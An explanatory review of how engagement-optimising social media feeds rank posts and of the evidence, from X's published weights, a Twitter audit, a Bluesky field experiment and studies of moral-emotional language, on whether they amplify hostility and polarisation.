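# Engagement-Optimising Feeds and Public Discourse: Evidence, Mechanisms and Controlled Experiments

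## What is an engagement-optimising feed?

A feed is the scrolling list of posts that a social network such as Facebook, Instagram or X (formerly Twitter) shows to a user who opens it. The simplest kind is the reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts the user follows, newest first. Researchers usually use it as their baseline for comparison. Most large networks now estimate how likely each user is to react to each post, and put the posts with the highest estimates first. The recorded reactions (likes, shares, replies, clicks and time spent on a post) are called engagement, and ordering a feed this way is called engagement-based ranking.

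Social networks rank posts partly because the accounts a person follows often publish more than that person will ever read. They also have a commercial reason, because they sell advertising and earn more when people stay longer. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarises critics' worry that choosing posts this way favours sensational and polarising material and may deepen political divisions.

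### From candidate posts to a ranked list

X's default feed, "For You", is the best worked example because X is the only major network that publishes parts of its ranking code. The documentation that X (2026) released with the code describes the steps that produce the feed.

The system first gathers candidate posts. One component holds recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. Another searches the rest of the network. It represents the user's history and every post as lists of numbers, and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. A developer's walkthrough of the code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, puts the resulting pool at a few thousand posts. The system then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

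A neural network, which X adapted from its Grok chatbot model, then predicts how the user will respond to each candidate post, based on what they have liked, replied to and shared. It estimates the probability that the user will like, reply to, repost or click on the post, or follow its author. It also estimates the probability that they will mute or block the author, or report the post. The network assesses each candidate separately, so a post's probabilities do not depend on which other posts are in the pool.

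A single formula turns these probabilities into one number per post:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

The symbol Σ means "sum", so a post's score is the probability of each reaction multiplied by its weight, added up across all reactions. The network learns the probabilities from past behaviour. The company sets the weights, with negative weights for unwelcome reactions such as reports. The system sorts the posts by score, keeps the top of the list and runs final filters to remove deleted posts, spam and violent material. X keeps 50 posts after sorting and shows 35, and the extra posts replace any that the final filters remove.

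An invented example shows how much a post's ranking can depend on the weights given to likes and replies. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a calm post and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. The same user has a 4% chance of liking an insulting post and a 3% chance of replying to it. The company counts a like as 1 and a reply as 10.

- Calm post: (1 × 0.10) + (10 × 0.005) = 0.15
- Insulting post: (1 × 0.04) + (10 × 0.03) = 0.34

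The insulting post scores much higher. If the company sets both weights to 1, the calm post ranks first, with 0.105 to the insulting post's 0.07. The insulting post ranks first only when the reply weight is above 2.4. The sum has no term for tone or truth, so hostility can affect the ranking only through the reactions it is predicted to provoke. The example therefore depends on the assumption that insults draw more replies than calm posts do, which needs separate evidence.

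### Facebook's 2018 change

Much of the public argument about such formulas goes back to Facebook. CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, based on leaked internal documents, reports that engagement on Facebook had been falling, and that the company settled on a new metric, "meaningful social interactions", in December 2017 and launched it early the next year. When Gizmodo published a batch of the documents, it recalled that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had presented the metric as a way to prioritise personal connections.

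In practice, the metric assigned points to each type of interaction. In the first half of 2018, a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a reply to an event invitation earned 15, according to an internal note described in a CNN report carried by KEYT. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a digest of the leaked material, lists written comments at 15 to 30 points. Facebook had derived the scale from experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. It used the results to predict how many additional posts people would write after each kind of feedback. The points therefore reflected how well a reaction kept people posting, which is different from how meaningful they found it.

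The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* revealed that Facebook had counted every emoji reaction, including the angry face and the heart, as five likes since 2017. Staff proposed a lower weight in 2019, but the company dropped the idea at the last moment. It reduced the angry face to one and a half likes in 2020, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*.

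Publishers noticed the new metric quickly. The Wall Street Journal (2021) described an email in which Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of one of his company's articles, a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who attacked BuzzFeed for writing it or argued with one another about race, while the company's pieces on animals and self-care struggled to reach readers. The story is only suggestive, because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook traffic and had an interest in the outcome, and nobody knows how the same article would have fared under the old weights. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reports that Facebook defended the change and attributed partisan division to a longer history.

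### What X's code contains

Twitter (now X) first published part of its ranking code in 2023. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics noted at the time that, taken at face value, an accompanying file gave a reply the weight of 27 reposts and a like the weight of half a repost. According to Social Media Today, the company then let the public code go out of date. X released code again in January 2026, but researchers told Engadget that the release lacked what they would need to understand how the site now works (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026).

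The 13 August 2026 release went much further because it included the working weights. The Russian-language report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the main ones.

| Predicted reaction | Weight | In likes |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Repost | 1 | 2 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 8 |
| Reply | 5 | 10 |
| Quote | 5 | 10 |
| Send by private message | 5 | 10 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 40 |
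| Block the author | −31.2 | −62.4 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −86.4 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −117.6 |
| Report | −234 | −468 |

The invented example above has a ratio of ten likes to a reply. Within a day, users misread the bottom row as meaning that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a note to the code on 14 August to correct them. The weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports the post has already received. On average, a viewer is more than a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it, so the weight has to be huge to have any influence.

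Suppose that, in the invented example, only the insulting post risks a negative reaction. For reports alone to erase its 0.19 lead, the viewer's chance of reporting it would have to reach about 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. At X's average ratio of reports to likes, a post with a 4% chance of a like has a report chance below 0.004%, which would lower its score by less than 0.02. The "not interested" button could erase the lead more easily, at a predicted chance of 0.22%. Whether X's formula raises or lowers a hostile post therefore depends on probabilities that vary from viewer to viewer, and cannot be determined from the weights alone.

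After calculating the sum, X makes several adjustments. It multiplies the score of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. It also reduces the scores of successive posts by one author, to 62.5% for the second post and 43.75% for the third, with a floor of 25%. When two users follow each other, the reply weight on their original posts rises from 5 to 20, so those posts rank higher if the model predicts that the user will reply.

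X has continued to change the settings. In October 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, said the company was developing models that better predict viewing time and completed reading, though the effect on feeds was uncertain, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Time had counted for little in the August code, since a predicted 125 seconds on a post added only as much as a like predicted with certainty. In the newest release, from early December, the like weight is 0.708 and the "not interested" weight is −55.72, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the changed files. The "not interested" penalty now equals about 79 likes, down from about 86 in August, although its raw weight is larger.

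A more important change in the same release is that X now looks up labels for posts that appear to fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X, a post with such a label gets no credit for the replies it is likely to attract. Mick could not confirm that this rule is live, because one switch is missing from the public code. He also found a rule, built but switched off, that would cut the score of strangers' posts by 70% if they have unusually many reposts relative to their likes. X calls it "negativity". X's engineers evidently suspect that some engagement is a bad sign, which is close to what the critics have been arguing.

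X's published code is of limited use for studying how the feed affects public discussion. It comes with synthetic data instead of users' records, so outsiders can read the weights but cannot reproduce the predictions for real people. They also cannot check that X's servers run the published settings, so they have to look at people's feeds to find out what those people see.

### Four claims in one

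The popular charge against engagement-based ranking runs together several claims that call for different evidence.

1. The feed shows people more hostility than they would otherwise see. This is a claim about amplification, the extra exposure that a kind of post gets under one ranking compared with a stated baseline. Researchers test it by comparing feeds. They may count posts that express contempt or anger towards the opposing political side (out-group hostility), or posts with a high toxicity score, a classifier's rating of rude or disrespectful language likely to make someone leave a discussion.
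2. The engagement objective is the cause. A ranked feed differs from a chronological one in several ways at once; it brings in strangers' posts and older posts, for instance. Hostility might come in with the strangers, whatever the weights.
3. Exposure changes readers. People who see more hostile posts come to feel or think differently about the other side.
4. Ranking changes what is written. People learn which posts get an audience, and they write more of them.

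Any of these can be true while another is false. A feed might be full of insults without changing readers' opinions. Ranking might also lead politicians and publishers to write more crudely, which would make the chronological feed nastier too, so comparing the two feeds would understate the harm. The complaint that X favours posts by Musk and accounts close to his views is a different one, about bias towards particular people, and would need separate tests.

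### How researchers measure an effect

Claims about readers usually concern affective polarisation, the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and their warmth towards the other. The standard way to measure it is the feeling thermometer, a survey question on which respondents rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 degrees (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 degrees. Many surveys add questions about social distance, such as how respondents would feel about having a supporter of the other party as a neighbour or in-law. The two kinds of question can measure different things, and Stray and colleagues combined them into an index.

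Studies use different scales, so researchers often report effects in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If thermometer gaps had a standard deviation of 30 degrees, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would be 3 degrees. If answers follow a bell curve, an increase of 0.2 standard deviations would move a person from the middle to about the 58th percentile, and an increase of 0.03 would move them to about the 51st.

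Stray and colleagues altered the feeds of volunteers on three networks for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Their index of affective polarisation fell by an average of 0.03 standard deviations, and the thermometer gap, one component of the index, narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. That change is tiny for any one person, but it equals two and a half years of increase at the average rate they give for the past few decades, 0.6 degrees a year. Both descriptions are correct, and the choice between them strongly affects the reader's impression.

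A correlation is not enough to show that a feed caused such a change. People who spend hours on a heated feed may be more hostile to the other party than people who don't, but they may have been hostile already and sought out heated content. Adjusting for age, education or party accounts only for differences that researchers have measured.

Random assignment solves this problem. When chance decides who gets which feed, temperament and past habits cannot influence the choice, and large groups will start out alike on average, even in traits that nobody recorded. Any later difference between the groups that is larger than chance would produce must then come from the feed. Stray and colleagues ran a field experiment, which means they randomised people who were using real platforms in daily life. They checked that the groups had similar demographics and that people had not dropped out of some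 groups more than others, since selective dropout would make the groups less comparable. The dropout check mattered because only 9,386 of the 17,095 people who installed the software stayed long enough and answered enough questions to be included.

The logic has two conditions. First, one participant's feed must not affect another participant. This condition is hard to meet on a social network, where people read and answer one another, and researchers call a breach of it interference. Second, random assignment must change only the feature being studied. An experiment that moves people from a ranked feed to a chronological one measures the effect of the whole switch, including any change in posts from strangers, so it cannot by itself show that the ranking weights caused the result.

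## Does ranking by engagement show people more hostile posts?

A direct way to find out is to compare the feed a platform's algorithm would show a user with the reverse-chronological feed the same user would see at the same moment. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this on Twitter in February 2023, before it became X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; journal version 2025). Their study is an audit, meaning it recorded what the algorithm showed without changing it.

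### The Twitter audit

The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users from an online panel. Participants had to follow at least 50 accounts and open Twitter several times a week. They could take part once in each of four short waves, which produced 1,730 sessions. In each session, a browser extension recorded the top of the user's algorithmic feed while an overlay hid the posts. The researchers also requested the newest posts from the accounts the user followed. They left out advertisements and private posts.

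Each user then rated the algorithm's first ten posts and the ten newest posts from followed accounts, usually shuffled together. For every post, users judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author was, and how the post made them feel. If a post was political, they also judged how far left or right it leaned and whether its author expressed hostility towards their political out-group, and reported how they felt about each side after reading it.

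Each person supplied both feeds, so neither differences between people nor differences in whom they follow can explain the results. Earlier studies had found that angry posts get more likes and reposts, but they could not show whether an algorithm had promoted those posts or users had chosen to follow angry accounts.

The posts the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. They also expressed more sadness and anxiety, though these differences were about half as large. The algorithm's political posts were more partisan and more hostile to the out-group, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Users said these political posts made them feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own, by 0.08.

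If ratings followed a bell curve, an increase of 0.47 standard deviations would move a post from the 50th percentile of the chronological feed to about the 68th for anger, and an increase of 0.24 would move it from the 50th to about the 59th for out-group hostility. These shifts are moderate, and both feeds still contain plenty of calm posts.

Two checks make the results more credible. Partisan readers may see hostility where none was meant, so the researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, label the posts. Its labels led to similar conclusions. The researchers tested 26 outcomes, enough for one or two to look significant by luck at the usual 5% threshold, so they also applied a stricter correction that keeps the expected share of false findings to 1%. All the significant results remained significant.

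Milli and colleagues expected the algorithm's posts to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their algorithms partly on whether users come back. Readers did report more happiness, but they also reported more anger and more of the other two emotions the study measured.

The 0.17 figure for feelings about the other side is based on what users reported straight after reading a post, so it is little evidence of how they felt a week later. It is therefore not comparable with the 0.03 standard deviations that Stray and colleagues found, which came from surveys of people who had used altered feeds for much longer.

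### What users said they wanted

Spending more time on a feed doesn't necessarily mean that people like the extra anger in it, because they may linger on a post they would rather not have seen. Engagement is at best an indirect sign of what people say they value, as Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. This weakens any defence a platform could base on Twitter's own experiments, which had shown that users spend more time on the service with the algorithmic feed than with the chronological one.

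Milli and colleagues therefore measured stated preference by asking users whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like the one they were shown (the 2025 journal version includes the question). Users did not prefer the political posts chosen by the algorithm to those in the chronological feed, which weakens the platform's defence for the posts that matter most to public debate.

The researchers then built a third feed from the posts they had already collected, choosing those that each user said they valued most. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and out-group hostility than the algorithm's feed, but it may also have shown people more political posts that they already agreed with. One plausible reason is that Democrats, for example, reject attacks on Democrats more readily than attacks on Republicans.

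This part of the study was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to the analysis in advance. The new feed could only reorder posts from the two existing feeds. Nobody used it, so the audit cannot show whether people would have stayed on a network that ranked posts this way or kept answering the survey questions that the ranking required.

### Two feeds that differ in several ways

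The audit shows that posts in Twitter's algorithmic feed were angrier and more hostile than those in the chronological feed. The audit is weaker evidence that optimising for engagement caused this, because the two feeds differed in other ways.

The largest difference is that only the algorithmic feed contained posts from accounts the user didn't follow. Suppose 5% of posts from followed accounts are hostile, and 15% of posts from other accounts. A feed that takes half its posts from each group will be 10% hostile, twice the share in the chronological feed, even if the software picks the posts from unfollowed accounts at random. An audit of the finished feed cannot separate this effect from the effect of the ranking weights.

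The ten newest posts come from whoever posted in the last few minutes, so they often include posts from news agencies that post all day. The algorithm can also show older posts that have had time to collect reactions. The chronological feed is a useful baseline because users can switch to it, but it favours accounts that post constantly.

A user who follows a politician may enjoy that politician's angriest posts but have no way to ask for only those. An algorithm that picks them out could be giving the user what they would have chosen with finer controls. The researchers included the stated-preference questions to address this objection, and users' answers indicated that they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked.

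### Which accounts gained

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed the same data by account instead of by post. About 77% of the participants leaned left, so they matched each of the 188 right-leaning participants with a similar left-leaning one and compared the feeds of these 376 people.

The account of Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter a few months earlier, appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of them and in the algorithmic feeds of 179. Participants followed his account more than any other, so some prominence was likely in either feed. Six news organisations, including the New York Times, the Associated Press and Fox News, were among the ten most widely seen accounts in the chronological feeds. None of them made the top ten in the algorithmic feeds, where right-wing commentators such as Jack Posobiec took their place.

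Right-leaning accounts gained visibility overall, whether the viewer was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. Accounts also gained visibility if they posted more agitating material, or if Musk had replied to them or reposted them. They lost visibility if they posted more about politics, or if they held the old verification badge that Twitter had given to officials, businesses and other established accounts. Once the researchers controlled for Musk's attention, verification and posting style, the advantage of right-leaning accounts disappeared.

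Right-leaning accounts did reach more people, but the result suggests that left-leaning accounts that behaved the same way and got the same attention from Musk would have reached about as many. This is a correlation, and Musk may have replied to accounts that were already spreading quickly, in which case their visibility partly caused his attention.

The reanalysis suggests that some of the extra anger in the algorithmic feed probably came from agitators replacing news agencies, and some may have come from selecting the angriest posts by the same speakers. The audit also took place in February 2023, when Twitter had a new owner, Elon Musk. The algorithm was probably close to the one the company published a month later, but outsiders can't tell how much of Musk's reach came from ordinary predictions of engagement. The result may therefore reflect Twitter under its new owner as much as engagement-based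 ranking in general.

Hostility and partisan lean are separate questions, since a feed can favour one party's measured speeches or promote insults from both parties equally. Twitter's study, which Huszár and colleagues published in 2022 using data from before Musk took over, included a group of about two million users with a reverse-chronological feed. As Efstratiou and colleagues summarise it, the algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but the study found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups. In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) ran 323 tests with fake accounts trained on either Republican or Democratic videos. The Republican accounts received about 11.8% more recommendations that matched their side than the Democratic accounts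 did, and the Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side. Attacks on the other party accounted for most of the imbalance, so lean and hostility were hard to separate on TikTok. Neither study shows that engagement-based ranking must favour the right. The lean could depend on who uses a network and how they post, and could reverse on a network with different users.

### An experiment with feeds the researchers wrote

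Researchers can get around the audit's main weakness by writing the algorithms themselves. Bluesky, a network that looks much like Twitter, lets outsiders build feeds that its users can install. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) used it for a field experiment around the 2024 US presidential election, reported in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*.

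The researchers recruited 2,000 active Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly gave each person one of three feeds for eight weeks. Participants had to keep that feed as their default, log in twice a day, react or post at least three times a week and fill in a weekly survey. The researchers collected about 20 million posts. They filtered out spam, bots, pornography and hate speech before building the feeds, so the experiment covers the everyday hostility that remains after moderation.

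The three feeds worked as follows.

- **Reverse-chronological.** The newest posts came first. The supplement to the paper describes this feed as a sample from the whole of Bluesky, so it was different from the usual chronological feed, which contains only followed accounts.
- **Engagement-based.** The software gathered the posts that had drawn the most engagement over the past day and the past week. Then, much as X's system does, it looked for the posts that most closely matched those the participant had already liked. A post did well if it was popular in general and resembled what this person had reacted to before.
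- **Diversified extremity.** This feed started from the engagement-based ranking and adjusted the political posts. The aim was to reduce the influence of a small number of extreme users.

For the political posts in the third feed, the researchers used a simple weighted sum:

score = α × P(toxic) + β × P(constructive) + γ × (author is a superposter)

P(toxic) and P(constructive) are scores from Perspective, a Google tool for rating comments. P(toxic) estimates the probability that a reader would call the post toxic, and P(constructive) estimates the probability that a reader would say it makes specific or well-reasoned points without provocation. A superposter is someone who posts more than five times in 24 hours, which put them in roughly the most active 1% of users, and the count resets daily. The researchers chose the weights α, β and γ so that toxicity and superposting lower a post's rank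 and constructiveness raises it. Non-political posts kept their engagement ranking.

The engagement-based feed is simpler than X's. It has no separate weights for replies, shares and reports, and no large neural network to predict them. This makes it less useful for learning what X does but better for testing the general claim, because nothing in the feed refers to hostility, the owner's account or any commercial aim. Strangers' posts also confound this comparison less than they did the Twitter audit. The chronological feed contained them too, so their presence alone cannot explain the difference between the two feeds.

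### More outrage, and a smaller rise in toxicity

The engagement-based feed showed people more contentious posts. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that moral outrage and political content rose most, by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. The post-election figure seems to describe moral outrage alone, since Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a 57.3% rise in political posts after the election.

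Toxic posts rose much less than political posts. Reading notes on the paper on Fabio Giglietto's website give an increase of 13% to 17%. The reported percentages are relative increases, so the size of each change depends on the starting point. Kellogg Insight reports that 6% of posts across Bluesky were toxic and nearly a quarter were political, and the chronological feed stayed close to these rates. A 17% increase therefore means about 7 toxic posts in every 100 instead of 6, which most people would not notice. A 57.3% increase in political posts means roughly 38 in every 100 instead of 24, which is easy to notice.

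Toxicity is also an imperfect measure of hostility. One of the supplement's examples of a toxic post celebrates a better interface for the 3D software Blender, in capitals and with a lot of swearing. A post that politely calls the other party a threat to the country may get a low toxicity score. Outrage comes closer to what critics of social media worry about, but not all outrage is hostility towards political opponents, and some of it is a reasonable response to events.

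Brady and colleagues also had trouble with one of their own classifiers, which they had trained to recognise posts about social groups. After the experiment, they found that it agreed with human coders only 62% of the time, below their minimum of 70%. They replaced it with a prompted language model that agreed with the coders on 80% of the same posts. Some of the examples in its prompt came from those posts, so 80% may be slightly too high. The classifiers for moral and emotional language had met the minimum, at 82% and 76%.

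In every week of the experiment, posts in participants' feeds from accounts they did not follow were more toxic than posts from accounts they followed. At the peak, 15.8% of posts from accounts they did not follow were toxic, against 10.0% of the rest. Brady and colleagues conclude that platform-wide popularity contributes most to the spread of toxic political posts, and a person's own past likes contribute less. The gap only partly supports this, because it also appeared in the chronological feed, where popularity played no role. People may follow accounts that are politer than average. To settle the matter, researchers would have to give some users a feed ranked only by platform-wide popularity and others a feed ranked only by their own past likes.

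The gap between the feeds grew after the election. The number of posts, likes and follows on Bluesky also rose more than tenfold between August and December 2024, as users left X and the election drew attention to the platform. In a sample of nearly 2,900 accounts, people who joined from September onwards expressed somewhat more outrage than earlier users, but were no more toxic. These newcomers may help to explain why the gap widened, because a ranking that favours outrage has more effect when there is more outrage to choose from. They cannot explain why the two feeds differed on the same day, since both drew on the same network.

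Bluesky's users lean left, so there was little right-wing content to promote, yet the engagement-based feed still raised outrage. This is some of the better evidence that whether a feed raises outrage is a separate question from whether it promotes right-wing content.

### What participants believed about other people

The weekly surveys asked participants how they thought Democrats and Republicans felt about each other, on a scale from 0 (strong dislike) to 100 (strong liking). People with the engagement-based feed perceived more animosity than people with the chronological feed, especially after the election. The difference was about 3.5 to 4.5 points, according to Giglietto's notes. This perception can change without a change in a person's own views. The researchers also asked about six political issues, including abortion, immigration and gun control, and found no significant change in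 how extreme people's positions were.

The result on social norms was a surprise. Brady and colleagues had predicted that people who saw more toxic posts would come to think that other users found them acceptable. The opposite happened. On a 100-point scale, people with the engagement-based feed rated other users' acceptance of toxic political posts about 5 points lower than people with the chronological feed did, both before and after the election. They also judged such posts about 4 points less acceptable themselves. They thought their network was less tolerant of toxicity than it actually was. (Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying the reverse, but the figures in the supplement are clear.)

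Brady's explanation, given to Kellogg Insight, is that toxic posts often draw arguments. A reader who sees an insult and twenty angry replies may reasonably conclude that people disapprove of the insult. This is plausible, but Brady offered it after seeing the result, and the experiment did not test it.

Participants also misjudged how common toxic posts were. Those with the chronological feed overestimated the share on Bluesky by about 33 percentage points. Before the election, those with the engagement-based feed gave estimates almost 4 points lower, although they were seeing more toxic posts. The question was about Bluesky as a whole, and participants may have based their answers on years of using other networks. The study gives little support to the idea that seeing more toxic posts leads people to think toxicity is widespread.

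The engagement-based feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. The diversified extremity feed had no detectable effect on behaviour either, although after the election its users reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did. The researchers also found no difference in how often participants logged in. They take this as a sign that platforms could reduce divisive content without losing users, but the login figures are weak evidence because the study required everyone to log in twice a day.

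### What the referees questioned

*Nature* accepted the study as a registered report, so referees reviewed the plan before the data existed and again once the results were in. The journal published their reports and the authors' replies with the paper. The referees' objections are a good guide to how strong a conclusion the experiment can support.

One referee thought that comparing the contents of the feeds was "almost like a manipulation check", a test of whether the researchers' software did what they had built it to do. The researchers replied that earlier work had measured narrower things, such as toxicity or anger, and that nobody had established the effect for moral and group-related content more widely. The objection is stronger for the diversified extremity feed, because the researchers had given it a penalty for toxicity, which made a fall in toxic political posts almost certain.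 Kellogg Insight is therefore wrong to say that the feed's designers made no decisions about content. The objection is weaker for the engagement-based feed, because the researchers had not programmed it to select outrage, so the discovery that it did is a real finding.

The same referee objected to the redesigned feed's original name, "representative diversification", because a representative feed could simply pick posts at random. The researchers changed the name to "diversified extremity", which is more accurate, though neither name reflects the feed's penalty for rude political posts.

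The formula rewarded constructive posts, yet the redesigned feed showed slightly fewer of them than the engagement-based feed. The researchers found two causes after a referee asked why. About 10% of the posts that Perspective labelled constructive also expressed moral outrage. These were typically reasoned arguments that ended with a sentence of condemnation, and the engagement-based feed promoted them along with other outrage. Superposters also wrote more constructive posts and more toxic posts than other people on average, so the penalty for frequent posting removed some of both. The three rules each looked sensible on their own but partly worked against each other, which matters to anyone designing a healthier feed.

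Uneven dropout could also have biased the comparison slightly, if people who left out of boredom differed from those who stayed. Of the 2,000 people who enrolled, 1,834 opened their assigned feed and 1,475 took part long enough to be included. Among those who opened it, 21.8% dropped out with the chronological feed, 19.7% with the engagement-based feed and 17.2% with the redesigned one. According to the paper, chance could explain differences of this size, and the main results held under looser exclusion rules. The researchers had already lowered the threshold for inclusion from 75% of the study to 63%, with the editor's approval, to keep more participants.

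The referee also objected that the main results were not corrected for the number of tests. The authors had argued that no correction was needed because they had predicted the direction of each effect in advance, but in reply they conceded that this does not remove the problem. They added a correction for the exploratory outcomes and kept the main analysis as planned, arguing that their conclusions rest on a pattern across many outcomes. The lack of correction in the main analysis matters little for moral outrage, where the effect was large, but more for results such as the redesigned feed's influence on perceived norms, which was significant before the election and narrowly missed significance after it.

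The most important objection concerned the finding that behaviour did not change. A null result may mean that there is no effect, or that the study was too small to detect one. When asked which it was, the authors calculated what their data could exclude. For most kinds of content, they could rule out a fall in engagement of roughly 50% to 70%, or a rise of 100% to 175%. The study would therefore have missed an increase of a third, which a platform would regard as enormous. It gives no good reason to believe that the feed has no effect on people's behaviour.

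The estimates are so imprecise because very few participants reacted to toxic posts. According to Giglietto's notes, only 13.6% did so during the experiment, and the most active 5% accounted for three quarters of those reactions. An engagement-based feed that learns from popularity across the whole network can therefore show outrage to many people who never asked for it, because a small minority likes and shares it.

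## Why do hostile posts win engagement?

An engagement-based feed can promote outrage only if outrage draws more reactions than calmer posts do. The Bluesky experiment suggests that it does, since the researchers put nothing about outrage into the feed's formula. The experiment doesn't show why people react to such posts or whether they are glad to have seen them. Psychologists first studied the subject by counting words in large collections of posts.

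### Moral words and political opponents

Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They used one list of moral words and another of emotional words, and focused on words that were on both, such as "hate". They controlled for other influences on sharing, such as the number of followers the tweeter had.

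Each moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with about 20% more retweets (19% for gun control, 17% for same-sex marriage and 24% for climate change). The effect multiplies, so a tweet with three such words would get about 1.2³ = 1.73 times the retweets of a similar tweet with none. Words that were only moral or only emotional had weaker effects, and no effect in tweets about gun control.

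Moral emotion includes much more than hostility. In tweets about same-sex marriage, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92% more retweets and each negative one with 13% fewer, at a time when most online opinion on the topic was favourable. In tweets about climate change, negative words were associated with more retweets, while positive words showed no clear association. Sadness was associated with fewer retweets on all three topics studied.

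*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analysed 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news organisations and members of Congress. It counted words that refer to the other political side, including politicians' names and labels such as "leftist" or "right-wing". Each such word was associated with about 67% more shares (41% for news organisations and 99% for members of Congress), compared with 14% for each negative emotional word. Words about the author's own side had no reliable association with shares. On Facebook, each word about the other side was also associated with more than twice as many angry reactions.

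Counting words shows whether a post mentions opponents, but not what it says about them. One of the most popular posts from liberal news outlets on Facebook simply announced that President Trump had been impeached. Most of the news posts date from 2018 to 2020, when liberal outlets could hardly report on the government without naming the other side. But coverage of the government can't fully explain the effect, because conservative accounts showed the same pattern, and the effect was larger (91%) when the researchers counted only labels, not names.

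Rathje and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that sharing is public, so someone who shares an attack on the other party also shows friends which side they are on. Attention may matter too. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* summarises a psychological theory in which moral-emotional words stand out to readers, and features such as likes strengthen the habit of sharing posts that contain them.

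People can show loyalty to their own side without attacking the other. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examined posts by partisan accounts around the attempt on Trump's life and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race in July 2024. Hostility to the other side was ordinarily the best predictor of engagement for both parties, but right after these events, expressions of solidarity predicted engagement much better than before.

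### The letters X, Y and Z

With enough tweets, even an absurd theory can pass the usual statistical tests. Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, showed this by counting the letters X, Y and Z in six collections of tweets. In four of the six, tweets with more of these letters tended to get more retweets. In the #MeToo collection, each extra letter was associated with 13% more retweets.

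Burton and colleagues first reproduced the 2017 result from its original data. In the six new collections, moral-emotional words were associated with more retweets in only two, those on Covid-19 and on the Mueller investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 US election. They were associated with fewer retweets in the #MeToo tweets and had no clear association with retweets in the other three. When the researchers added the original study's controls, the effect disappeared for Covid-19 and stayed at 27% for the Mueller investigation. In five of the six collections, the letter count on its own predicted sharing better than the count of moral-emotional words.

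Some of these tests were weak. The collections on Brexit and the Women's March had fewer than 6,000 tweets each. The 2016 election collection contained only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it could not show how posts that spread differ from those that don't. The #MeToo result is harder to dismiss because it came from 151,035 tweets and was in the opposite direction.

Brady, Rathje and colleagues responded in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* with a replication on a new sample of 849,266, using an analysis they had fixed in advance. They found an increase of 15% per word in the new data and about 12% when they pooled the available studies. FORRT's *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, gives the pooled figure as 13% (margin of error 6% to 20%).

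The original correlation was therefore probably not due to chance, though the estimate was too large. Burton and colleagues' main objection still holds, because repeating a correlation on more tweets doesn't show that the words cause the sharing. On a network that ranks posts, share counts also partly reflect the ranking. Suppose 1% of viewers share a post, whether it is angry or calm. If the algorithm shows the angry post to 10,000 people and the calm one to 5,000, the angry post gets 100 shares and the calm one 50, solely because more people saw the angry one.

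### Hiding toxic posts

Researchers can avoid both problems by randomly varying what people see. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) did this with toxic posts in a field experiment described in *Toxic content and user engagement on social media*. They recruited 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube, according to *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), a ProMarket article by one of the researchers. All participants installed a browser extension, which for six weeks hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group and left the others' feeds unchanged. In an early draft of the paper, the researchers reported that the software classed 6.6% of the content displayed as toxic.

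People who saw less toxicity spent less time on the networks, saw fewer advertisements and engaged less by other measures too. Because the filter was assigned at random, this is much better evidence that toxic posts hold people's attention than the word counts are. Removing such posts may therefore lose a company money.

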